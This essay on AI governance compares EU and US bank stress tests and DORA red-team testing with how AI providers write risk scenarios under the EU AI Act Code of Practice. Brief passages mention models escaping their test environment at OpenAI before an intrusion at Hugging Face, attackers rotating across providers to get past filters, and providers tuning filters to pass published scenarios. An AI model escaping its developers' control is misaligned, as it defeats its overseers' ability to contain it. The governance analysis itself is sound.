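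Whoever writes the scenario can also change the result, even if the banks stay the same. In the 2026 US test, the capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* attribute an improvement of 0.5 points to higher net interest income, which higher loan losses and other items partly offset. The Asian Banker attributes the milder result to the Federal Reserve's interest rate assumptions, not to better loans.

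The Federal Reserve normally uses the test to set a "stress capital buffer", an addition to each bank's binding capital requirement. In 2026 it left the buffers unchanged, and Barchart's *Federal Reserve to release 2026 bank stress test results on June 24* (2026) reports that they will stay unchanged until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that waiting for public comments would let it correct deficiencies in its models. Supervisors still disagree about how to model recessions, despite having plenty of data and long experience.

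### When the firm writes the scenario

EU law also requires every bank to assess how much capital it needs. In this internal capital adequacy assessment process, the bank chooses adverse scenarios that suit its business and runs them through its own models. A mortgage lender might focus on house prices, while a bank that finances shipping might focus on a collapse in trade. Supervisors examine the work in their annual review and can demand improvements or raise the bank's binding capital requirement. In the 2025 review, they told 100 banks to fix weaknesses, and 11% of their instructions concerned capital adequacy, including better stress testing.

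Insurers do something similar under Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, the EU's main law on insurance supervision. In its own risk and solvency assessment, an insurer judges how much capital it needs given its risks, its strategy and the risk limits its management has approved. An insurer that sells cyber policies might consider a single software flaw that leads thousands of customers to claim in the same week. Insurers must do the assessment regularly, repeat it without delay after any significant change in their risks, and report the results to their supervisor.

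The Directive states that this assessment is not for calculating a capital requirement. Insurers calculate that requirement separately, using a standard formula or a model the supervisor has approved, and it is meant to give them enough capital to survive a year in 99.5% of cases. In its own assessment, an insurer checks whether the assumptions behind the requirement fit its business. If they do not, the supervisor can in some cases require more capital.

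Recovery plans leave banks less freedom. The Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive requires a bank to explain how it would repair its finances after a severe deterioration. Under EBA guidelines from 2014, the plan should cover at least three scenarios: a crisis across the financial system, a crisis specific to the bank, and a combination of the two. Each has to be serious enough to threaten the bank with failure unless the bank acts in time. The supervisor reviews the plan within six months and can demand a better one. If the revised plan also falls short, the supervisor can order changes to the bank's business.

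A bank writes its own scenarios for its recovery plan, but the guidelines specify which kinds of event they must cover and how severe those events must be. The Code similarly specifies four systemic risks that providers must cover, but it has no equivalent rule on severity.

### The ECB's reverse stress test

In 2026, the ECB ran a stress test in which it set the minimum severity and banks wrote the scenarios. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes how 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would reduce their capital ratio by at least 300 basis points. About a fifth chose a larger fall.

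The ECB based the target on past falls in bank capital. In EU banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points, so the target is somewhat worse than a typical bad year. The ECB warns against comparing it with the results of the EU-wide test, which uses many conservative assumptions that make the figures hard to relate.

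Banks could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. They had to consider how a crisis might reach them through financial markets, the wider economy, and threats to safety and security such as armed conflict or cyber attacks, and to say how they would respond.

The banks' scenarios varied widely, with wars, broken supply chains and sanctions among the most common triggers. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Most banks translated their scenarios into losses sensibly. Others left out some of their most vulnerable loans, or had losses moving in an unexpected direction, for instance falling when they should have risen.

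Some banks needed far more extreme shocks than others to lose 300 basis points of capital. According to the ECB, this can mean either that a bank has few risks or that its models barely respond to shocks. Similarly, if an AI provider could construct a catastrophic scenario only from a string of far-fetched events, its model might be safe, or its staff might have thought too little about how people could misuse it.

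The banks' planned responses were the least convincing part. Fifty-nine per cent would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. These steps look reasonable for one bank, but in a real crisis many banks would be trying to sell to the same few buyers. Some banks also expected to expand their business during the crisis. The EU-wide test rules out such assumptions by requiring a static balance sheet.

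Cyber attacks were the most commonly listed operational disruption, with 86 banks including them and 57 ranking them first. Operational disruptions were the part of the exercise closest to the Code's subject matter, but they involved the least calculation. They did not count towards the 300 basis points, so banks did not have to show how much capital they would lose through them.

The ECB published combined and anonymous results. The test will not change any bank's capital guidance, but supervisors can consider weaknesses in a bank's work when they assess its governance, which could raise its binding capital requirement. The exercise replaced the reverse stress test that banks would otherwise have done in their internal capital assessments that year, so it added relatively little to their workload.

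### Scenarios that testers act out

Unlike a recession, many AI scenarios involve someone who is trying to cause harm. The closest parallel in financial supervision is threat-led penetration testing under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo this testing, normally at least once every three years.

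Specialists in threat intelligence first study who might attack the firm and how. They might find, for example, that a criminal group has been stealing suppliers' passwords to reach banks' payment systems. They use this research to propose attack scenarios, and a small team inside the firm selects at least three. Testers, called the "red team", then try to carry out these attacks on the firm's live systems over at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend those systems don't know a test is under way.

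The authority follows the test from planning to completion. Afterwards, the testers and defenders go through the attacks together, and the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority then confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. This confirmation does not certify that the firm is secure, and a firm can receive it even if the testers reached every target.

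### The tools side by side

The first table shows how each tool produces its scenarios, and the second what happens to the result.

| Tool | Author | Same for every firm? | Who sets the severity | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide bank test | ESRB and ECB | Yes | The authors | Capital ratio |
| US bank test | Federal Reserve | Yes | The author | Capital ratio |
| ECB reverse test | The bank | No | ECB, through a minimum loss | Capital ratio |
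| Internal capital assessment | The bank | No | The bank | Capital |
| Own risk and solvency assessment | The insurer | No | The insurer | Capital needed |
| Recovery plan | The bank | No, but some types are compulsory | Guidelines: close to failure | Capital, liquidity and other indicators |
| Threat-led penetration test | Intelligence specialists; the firm selects | No | Modelled on real attackers | Whether testers reach their targets |
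| The Code | The provider | No | The provider, within what is "appropriate" | None prescribed |

| Tool | Pass mark | Supervisor's challenge | Publication | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide bank test | None | Reviews data and models, visits banks | Bank by bank | Helps set non-binding capital guidance |
| US bank test | Minimum capital requirements serve as a benchmark | Does the calculation itself | Bank by bank | Normally sets a binding buffer |
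| ECB reverse test | None | Compares and questions submissions | Combined results | Follow-up; possible effect on the binding requirement |
| Internal capital assessment | No common one | Annual review | Very limited | Improvements or a higher requirement |
| Own risk and solvency assessment | The insurer's own limits | Reviews the insurer's report | Very limited | Better risk management; sometimes extra capital |
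| Recovery plan | The plan must be reasonably likely to work | Formal assessment | None | A revised plan or changes to the business |
| Threat-led penetration test | None | Follows the test throughout | None | A plan to fix weaknesses |
| The Code | The provider's own risk tiers | Can ask for information or test the model | Summary, where necessary | The provider decides on safeguards and release; the AI Office can act under the Act |

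The Code most resembles an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment. Insurers and AI providers both write scenarios for their own business, choose a method, and compare the results with limits they set themselves. Both must report to a supervisor and reassess their risks when those risks change materially. Neither supervisor uses a formula to turn the result into a numerical requirement. A bank's internal capital assessment is almost as similar, but supervisors use it more directly in deciding how much capital the bank must hold.

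An insurer's assessment, however, supplements a capital requirement that someone else has defined. If the insurer overlooks a risk, the capital held under that requirement may still be enough to cover the unexpected loss and protect policyholders. The Code sets no comparable minimum. If a provider overlooks an attack on hospitals, it may also fail to build the safeguards that would have stopped it. The comparison with insurers is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, because the Code relies on self-assessment where financial supervisors combine it with common rules.

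The Code is stricter than the EU-wide bank test in one respect. An AI provider may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, whereas a bank that does badly in the test can keep operating while it discusses capital with its supervisor. But the provider decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, while the ECB decides how a bank's fall in capital affects the capital guidance it gives that bank.

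The penetration test is a better model for the content of misuse scenarios than any form of capital assessment. It starts with a particular attacker, follows the attacker's steps and shows which defences fail, as a good scenario about hospital ransomware would. The Code similarly requires testers to be at least as skilled as the misuse actor. Under DORA, though, outside specialists help choose the attacker, so a bank cannot simply pick an unskilled one.

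A penetration test can also cover more of the pathway to harm, because a bank's testers attack the systems whose failure would cause it. An AI provider can hire people to get past its filters, but it cannot have them attack 300 hospitals to see how many would pay a ransom. Attacking a replica of a hospital network would give better evidence than guesswork, but the number of victims and the cost would still be estimates.

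### Loss records

A bank can estimate how many borrowers will default in a recession by looking at earlier recessions. Supervisors use the same history to judge how severe a scenario is. The ECB notes that the ESRB expresses the severity of its scenarios as the total change in GDP, which anyone can compare with past crises. No similar scale exists for comparing a ransomware attack, a manipulated election and a model that escapes its developer's control.

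Supervisors can also check old projections against later events. The EBA compared the misconduct losses that banks had projected in the 2023 baseline with their actual losses in 2023 and 2024, and found that banks tended to underestimate losses in the second year. AI providers could do this for frequent harms such as fraud, if they kept good records of misuse. For catastrophes, they have at most a few near misses to check against, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

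Banks' advantage here is smaller for unusual events. No bank has a long record of closures of the Strait of Hormuz, for example. The ECB dealt with this by basing the size of the loss on past crises without specifying the cause, but it could do so only because very different crises had all reduced the same capital ratio.

### Who bears the harm

A bank's shareholders bear its first losses. Depositors and taxpayers are at risk mainly when the capital runs out, so a bank that finishes a severe stress test with a capital ratio of 12% can still absorb further losses before they reach anyone else. Governments regulate bank capital because bank failures can do enormous damage to outsiders, but shareholders normally lose a great deal before that happens.

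In the hospital scenario, patients and hospitals suffer immediately, but the provider's accounts might look the same the next day. The provider could hold money or buy insurance to compensate the victims, and requiring this might be sensible for some purely financial harms, but compensation would not bring back a patient who died because the hospital had to cancel an operation.

This also affects how much one can trust a firm's own scenarios. A bank that badly underestimates its losses may go bankrupt, so its managers and shareholders have some reason to want accurate estimates. An AI provider risks lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but its losses from these may be small compared with the total harm, especially if nobody can trace an attack to its model.

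### Adversaries who adapt

Authorities can publish every detail of a bank scenario because doing so does not change how a recession would unfold, but an attacker could learn from a published AI scenario. Penetration tests under DORA stay confidential for the same reason. Some of the Code's secrecy is therefore unavoidable, even though it prevents outsiders from comparing AI providers as they can compare banks.

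Attackers can also move from one provider to another, which makes results hard to add up. The EBA can combine the losses of 64 banks into a total for the sector. But suppose five AI providers each stop 80% of attackers, and every attacker tries all five. If the safeguards fail independently, all five providers stop only about 33% of attackers (0.8⁵). The other two-thirds get help from at least one provider, even though each provider can accurately report that it stopped 80%.

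The ECB found a milder version of this problem in the plans of banks that all intended to sell assets at the same time. Firms that assess themselves separately tend to leave out what other firms are doing. A supervisor that receives every firm's plans, as the AI Office does, can notice the problem.

### No equivalent of capital

Capital is useful to supervisors largely because the same money can absorb many kinds of loss. A billion euros can cover losses on mortgages or shares, or a fine for misconduct, even if nobody foresaw which would occur. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's estimates can therefore ask for more capital without having to prove exactly where they are wrong.

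Safeguards on an AI model are much more specialised. A filter for dangerous biology doesn't stop an influence campaign. Access controls and shutdown procedures protect against a wider range of events, including unforeseen ones, but they don't work once copies of the model are running on other people's computers.

The distance to the next risk tier is an imperfect substitute for capital. If a provider considers a score of 80 on a hacking test dangerous, a model that scores 60 has 20 points to spare, but nobody knows how much harm those points represent, and they can't make up for a lack of room on a biology test. The Code's safety margin has the same limitation, since a wide margin for one risk does not offset a narrow one for another. The Model Report's comparison of risk with and without mitigations is perhaps more promising, but providers may express it in words or in units that do not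 match.

The scenarios have no common unit of measurement, so the AI Office can't adjust its response in steps as small as the ECB's after a stress test. The ECB can place a bank in a slightly higher bucket and recommend a little more capital, while the AI Office has to identify a particular analysis or safeguard that is missing or, in a serious case, restrict or withdraw the model.

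## Would scenarios set by the regulator work better?

If the AI Office wrote some of the scenarios, every provider would be analysing the same event, though there would still be no common unit of harm. Suppose two companies test their safeguards under their own scenarios. One assumes that attackers give up after a day and reports that its safeguards stop 90% of them. The other assumes that attackers keep trying for three months and reports 60%. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has the better safeguards.

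A regulator could also set a minimum severity, so that a provider could not choose an attack on one hospital when an attack on several hundred is plausible. It could remove some choices that a company might make in its own favour, such as assuming an amateur attacker to save on testing. But a company given a scenario, as banks have been for years, still has to work out what would happen in it, and that leaves other choices open.

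### How banks adjusted their models

In the EU-wide stress test, every bank gets the same scenario and calculates its losses with its own models. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) examined whether banks changed their credit loss models between the 2014 and 2016 tests in ways that lowered their projected losses.

Niepmann and Stebunovs could not see the banks' models, so they reconstructed them from the projected loss rates that the EBA publishes for each bank by country, type of loan and year. For the same 50 banks in both tests, they estimated how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then calculated the losses the banks would have projected if they had used one year's models with the other year's scenario and loans. The table shows total credit losses in the adverse scenario.

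| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

In each test, the models the banks used gave lower losses than the other year's models would have. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been about a third higher. The difference averaged only 1.7% of a bank's best-quality capital, but it was 15% for the ten banks that gained the most.

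Banks with the largest projected losses in the 2016 scenario under their old models tended to make the model changes that reduced those losses most, even after accounting for changes in the riskiness of their loans. Share prices rose more at banks with larger model-driven reductions, but so did the cost of insuring against those banks' default, which suggests that investors did not see the lower losses as a sign of safer lending.

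None of this proves that any particular bank cheated. Banks have good reasons to update their models, and the 2016 models predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 ones. A reconstructed model may also give odd results when applied to a different year's scenario. The summary in VoxEU's *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, however, describes some banks as manipulating the results. Niepmann and Stebunovs worked at the Federal Reserve, which runs its own models, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

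For AI, the study suggests that a common scenario would solve only part of the problem. A provider that had to analyse the hospital attack could still choose a convenient benchmark or baseline. But Niepmann and Stebunovs could find the pattern only because the banks had answered the same kind of question twice, in the same format, and the EBA had published the answers. If each bank had written its own scenario, nobody could have told whether its results changed because of a new model or a new scenario.

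### How accurate were the projections?

In *Back-testing European stress tests*, Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) developed the method that Niepmann and Stebunovs later used for a different question. They used the 2014 test, which covered 123 banks, to estimate how sensitive banks' losses were to the economy. They then predicted losses from European countries' actual growth, inflation and unemployment in 2014 and 2015, and compared these predictions with the losses in the banks' accounts.

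The predictions were fairly good, explaining 43% of the gap between actual losses and the banks' baseline projections in 2014 and 21% in 2015. Large banks were no more optimistic than small ones, and state-owned banks no more than private ones. But banks from countries with weaker banking systems tended to understate their losses, most clearly in Italy. The authorities did not seem to have written easier scenarios for those countries, so the leniency came from the loss estimates.

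The economy did slightly better than the baseline in those two years, with higher growth and lower unemployment. The back-test therefore shows that the projections were informative in ordinary times, but it is much weaker evidence of how informative they would be in a crisis.

The same method gave much worse results for the 2011 test. Camara and colleagues point to two differences: the ECB was far more involved in checking the 2014 results, and by then Europe had better arrangements for rescuing banks, which made it safer to reveal bad news. The 2011 data were also less detailed, so it is hard to say how much the checking contributed. Both tests used common scenarios, but only the 2014 test produced good predictions.

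Supervisors could also do the calculation themselves, as the Federal Reserve does, but their models have weaknesses too. Kupiec (2019), in *Stress testing and the representative bank model*, found that forecasts from a single model for all banks differed greatly from both the forecasts of bank-specific models and actual outcomes. Central Banking's *Stress tests vulnerable to ‘model risk’* describes research published by Germany's central bank in which small changes to a model changed the results greatly.

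Regulators may also have their own interests. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Bird and others, who found that the Federal Reserve appeared to flatter large banks in its published results and to be harsh on poorly capitalised ones. The AI Office could face similar temptations if it wanted to attract AI companies to Europe or to justify a decision it had already made.

### The American dispute over publishing the test

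US banks have long complained that they cannot see how the Federal Reserve calculates their losses in its stress test. The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would revise the test, and industry groups sued it the same month. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models' equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and any material change to the models.

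In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the central bank's staff expected this to make the test fairer, improve the models and spare banks unpleasant surprises. But they conceded that it could lead banks to converge on one way of modelling risk, or delay changes while risks built up in areas that the test treats mildly.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the proposal. His main objection, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), was that banks would game the test. They could buy assets whose risks the published models understate, or temporarily make their balance sheets look safer. Barr also expected banks to spend less on their own risk management, and to object to anything in the models that raised their capital requirements while ignoring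 anything that lowered them.

Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in recent tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115bn. The staff thought a new model of banks' income would largely offset this, but Barr doubted the offset would last. One reply, quoted by GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, is that supervisors can guard against gaming by using regular examinations to watch how banks' portfolios change.

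Early experience is inconclusive. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, only five comments arrived, and the Federal Reserve described the final scenarios as "substantially similar" to the proposed ones. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that capital fell by less in the test that followed than in any other since a reform in 2020. That fits Barr's earlier warning that the 2026 scenario was fairly mild, but it is not evidence of gaming.

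The Federal Reserve's board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 the central bank will also average each bank's results over two years, and it expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, who would use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital. Governor Barr similarly favours non-binding tests, combined with higher minimum capital, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

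The two sides agree that the supervisor should write the scenario but disagree about how much banks should see in advance. Their dispute suggests that companies have more reason to prepare for a published test when more depends on the result. If the AI Office used common scenarios to decide which questions to ask, providers would gain less by gaming them than if a bad result could keep a model off the market.

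### What could go wrong with common AI scenarios?

AI providers could prepare for a published scenario even more directly than banks can. A company that knew the Office would ask about hospital ransomware could train its filters on that kind of request until they stopped 95% of attackers. The same filters might stop only 60% of attackers who targeted a water utility, and the reported result would not show it. The Office could change the scenarios regularly, but that would make results harder to compare from year to year. Feldberg (2024) warned in testimony to the US Congress that American bank tests also risked becoming too predictable.

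Common scenarios could also give every provider the same blind spot. Suppose each of ten providers has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular route to harm. If they think independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them will include it, and the Office can then warn the others. If the Office writes the only list and has a 60% chance of including the route, nobody will be prepared in the other 40% of cases. The providers' advantage is smaller in practice because they read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts. And when the Office's list does include the route, all ten providers must consider it, whereas on average only three would have thought of it themselves, so the two approaches work best together.

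Some scenarios will not suit every model. A scenario about evading a filter on the provider's servers is irrelevant if anyone can download the model, and one about a coding agent may make no sense for a model that mainly generates images. The Office could specify the attacker and the target but let each provider describe the route, and let providers explain why a scenario does not apply. It would have to read those explanations sceptically, since ruling a scenario out takes a company less work than analysing it.

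Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. If the Office kept the steps of a biological attack confidential and published only the attacker and the size of the harm, outsiders could check little more than whether each provider had answered.

The regulator may also know less than the companies. OpenAI's staff noticed models escaping from their test environment two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, when an official in Brussels would have had little reason to write that scenario. But OpenAI let the evaluation continue, so inside knowledge doesn't guarantee a good scenario either. The Office sees every signatory's reports, so it can more easily notice when the same thing has gone wrong at two companies, though each company is better placed to explain why.

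These objections are strong reasons not to replace providers' scenarios with the regulator's, but much weaker reasons not to add a few common elements. Those elements could take at least four forms.

### A short mandatory list

The AI Office could write one or two scenarios for each specified systemic risk and require every provider to analyse them alongside its own. The Code already defines one attacker, an outside thief, quite precisely in a few words. The Office would need to define the attacker in each scenario as precisely, and add a target and a minimum amount of harm. It could draw on the scenarios its contractors are developing.

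The answers would show which companies' models help the same attacker most, and at which steps. METR's pilot on rogue deployments suggests that large companies will answer a common question, at least when taking part is voluntary. The Office could also ask any company that changed its method to report the result under the old method too. This would immediately reveal an adjustment like the one Niepmann and Stebunovs found.

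The most likely failure is that providers would put little effort into scenarios beyond the Office's list. A busy safety team might answer the Office's eight questions carefully and write two perfunctory scenarios of its own. To prevent this, the Office could require each provider to describe at least one serious pathway that the list omits.

The list could also go out of date. The Federal Reserve's staff planned to publish scenarios for comment in mid-October and finalise them by mid-February. A frontier AI company might release a new model in that time, so the Office would need a quick way to add a scenario after an incident.

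### A common template

With a template, providers would still write all the scenarios but would have to cover the same points: the attacker, their starting access, the steps, the victims, the size of the harm, the baseline and the places where safeguards act. The template could also include a question about which scenarios the provider considered and dropped. This design would need the fewest resources of the four, and the Office has already commissioned a reporting template for risk assessments.

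This design is also closest to what people proposed in 2026. GovAI's format for reporting biological uplift and Martino Lena's taxonomy of judgement calls would both standardise how providers report, but not which events they analyse.

A template would expose gaps quickly. If METR's sample scenario about the power grid were entered into one, for instance, the box for the attacker would be almost empty. Over several years, the Office could also see whether a company tended to change its baseline or attacker whenever the previous choice became inconvenient.

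But two companies can fill in the same box of the template with different things in mind. One might use "moderately skilled" for a computer science student and another for a professional criminal, so the template would need definitions or worked examples. The template also doesn't require scenarios to be severe, so a company could complete every box for a trivial incident.

### A fixed harmful outcome

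Here the AI Office would specify only the outcome. It might say that 300 hospitals lose access to their patient records for a week, and ask each provider to find the most plausible ways its model could contribute. The ECB's 2026 reverse stress test worked like this, except that the fixed outcome was a loss of capital.

This design uses what providers know about their own models while preventing them from choosing a trivial harm. It also gives attackers very little useful information, since knowing that it would be harmful for hospitals to lose their records does not help anyone cause that loss. A provider could work backwards from the harm with a fault tree. If a single failure were enough to cause it, such as a filter that did not cover contractors, the provider would know what to fix first.

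The Office would have no common measure like the capital ratio, so it would have to choose outcomes without one. For a cyber attack, it could count the hospitals affected and the days of disruption, and for a biological attack, perhaps deaths. A suitable outcome for manipulation is much harder to define. The Office could specify a change of two percentage points in an election result, but nobody could reliably say how much of that change a model had caused.

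A company could also describe an absurd chain of coincidences leading to the required outcome, to suggest that its model was safe. The AI Office would find this as hard to judge as the ECB found banks' extreme scenarios. The office could ask for several pathways, including the one with the fewest barriers, and have an outside specialist look for an easier one. Even a good answer would explain how the harm could happen without showing how likely it is.

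### Confidential challenge scenarios

The AI Office could also give a provider a scenario it had not seen and ask how its safeguards would perform. If the safeguards stopped 92% of attackers in the provider's own scenarios but only 55% in the Office's, the provider might have tuned them to the scenarios it had written, or chosen easy ones.

This design would take the most expertise of the four. The Office would need people who could invent a realistic attack, a secure way to send it to the provider, and enough staff to judge the response. A provider would also need time to run new tests, which could delay a release if the challenge came late.

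Each scenario can surprise a provider only once. Staff who change jobs, or outside testers who work for several providers, could pass on the details to other providers. The AI Office would have to keep writing new scenarios, and if it gave different ones to different providers, it could not easily compare the results. A provider that did badly might reasonably claim that its scenario was harder.

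Secrecy also weakens accountability. Michelle Bowman complained that the American stress test had limited transparency and no meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), and banks sued the Federal Reserve. The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing in advance how it designs challenges and how severe they can be, then releasing old challenges once they are no longer sensitive. The Federal Reserve publishes similar guides for variables such as unemployment. Barr's objection also applies here, since tighter rules about what a scenario may contain make the scenario easier to predict.

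### What the AI Office could require by law

The Act gives the Commission several ways to introduce these designs, but most would not bind companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

| Route | Designs it suits | Effect on signatories | Effect on non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | List, template, fixed outcome | They have agreed to read the Code in line with it | Shows how the Commission reads Article 55, but does not bind them |
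| Revised Code | All four | Applies to those that accept the new text | None directly |
| Harmonised standard | Template, fixed outcome | Optional; gives a presumption of conformity | The same |
| Common rules under Article 56 | All four, within the limits of Article 55 | Binding | Binding |

Guidance would be the quickest way to set scenarios. The Office could explain that an "appropriate" set of scenarios normally includes certain events, and that a company that leaves one out should say why. The Office can use guidance to interpret the existing duty but not to add a new one, so a company could challenge a long compulsory list in court. The Office could also circulate scenarios as relevant information under Measure 2.1. Signatories would have to take these scenarios into account but would not have to adopt them.

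A revision of the Code could set minimum content for scenarios in Measure 2.2, for example by restoring the pathways and sources of risk that the third draft required. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice as appropriate. But the Code is voluntary, so signatories that found a revision too demanding might leave and would then no longer be committed to writing scenarios at all.

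A harmonised standard would be open to every provider, including Meta. The presumption of conformity would give companies a strong incentive to follow it, but they could still prove compliance in another way. Standards bodies usually take years to write a standard, so a standard would suit a template better than a list of current threats. A public standard could set the procedure for confidential challenges, but it could not include their content.

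Only common rules would bind every provider. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt them in an implementing act if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code was ready in time, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate, so the Commission would first have to reverse that assessment. A company might dispute whether the Commission could still do so. The rules could only implement the existing duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. To go further, the Commission would have to ask the Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

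The Office may not need new rules for confidential challenges. Its powers to request information and evaluate models already cover every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It is less clear that this would oblige a company to analyse someone else's scenario from scratch. If the company refused and its existing documents were insufficient, the Commission could run the test itself under Article 92.
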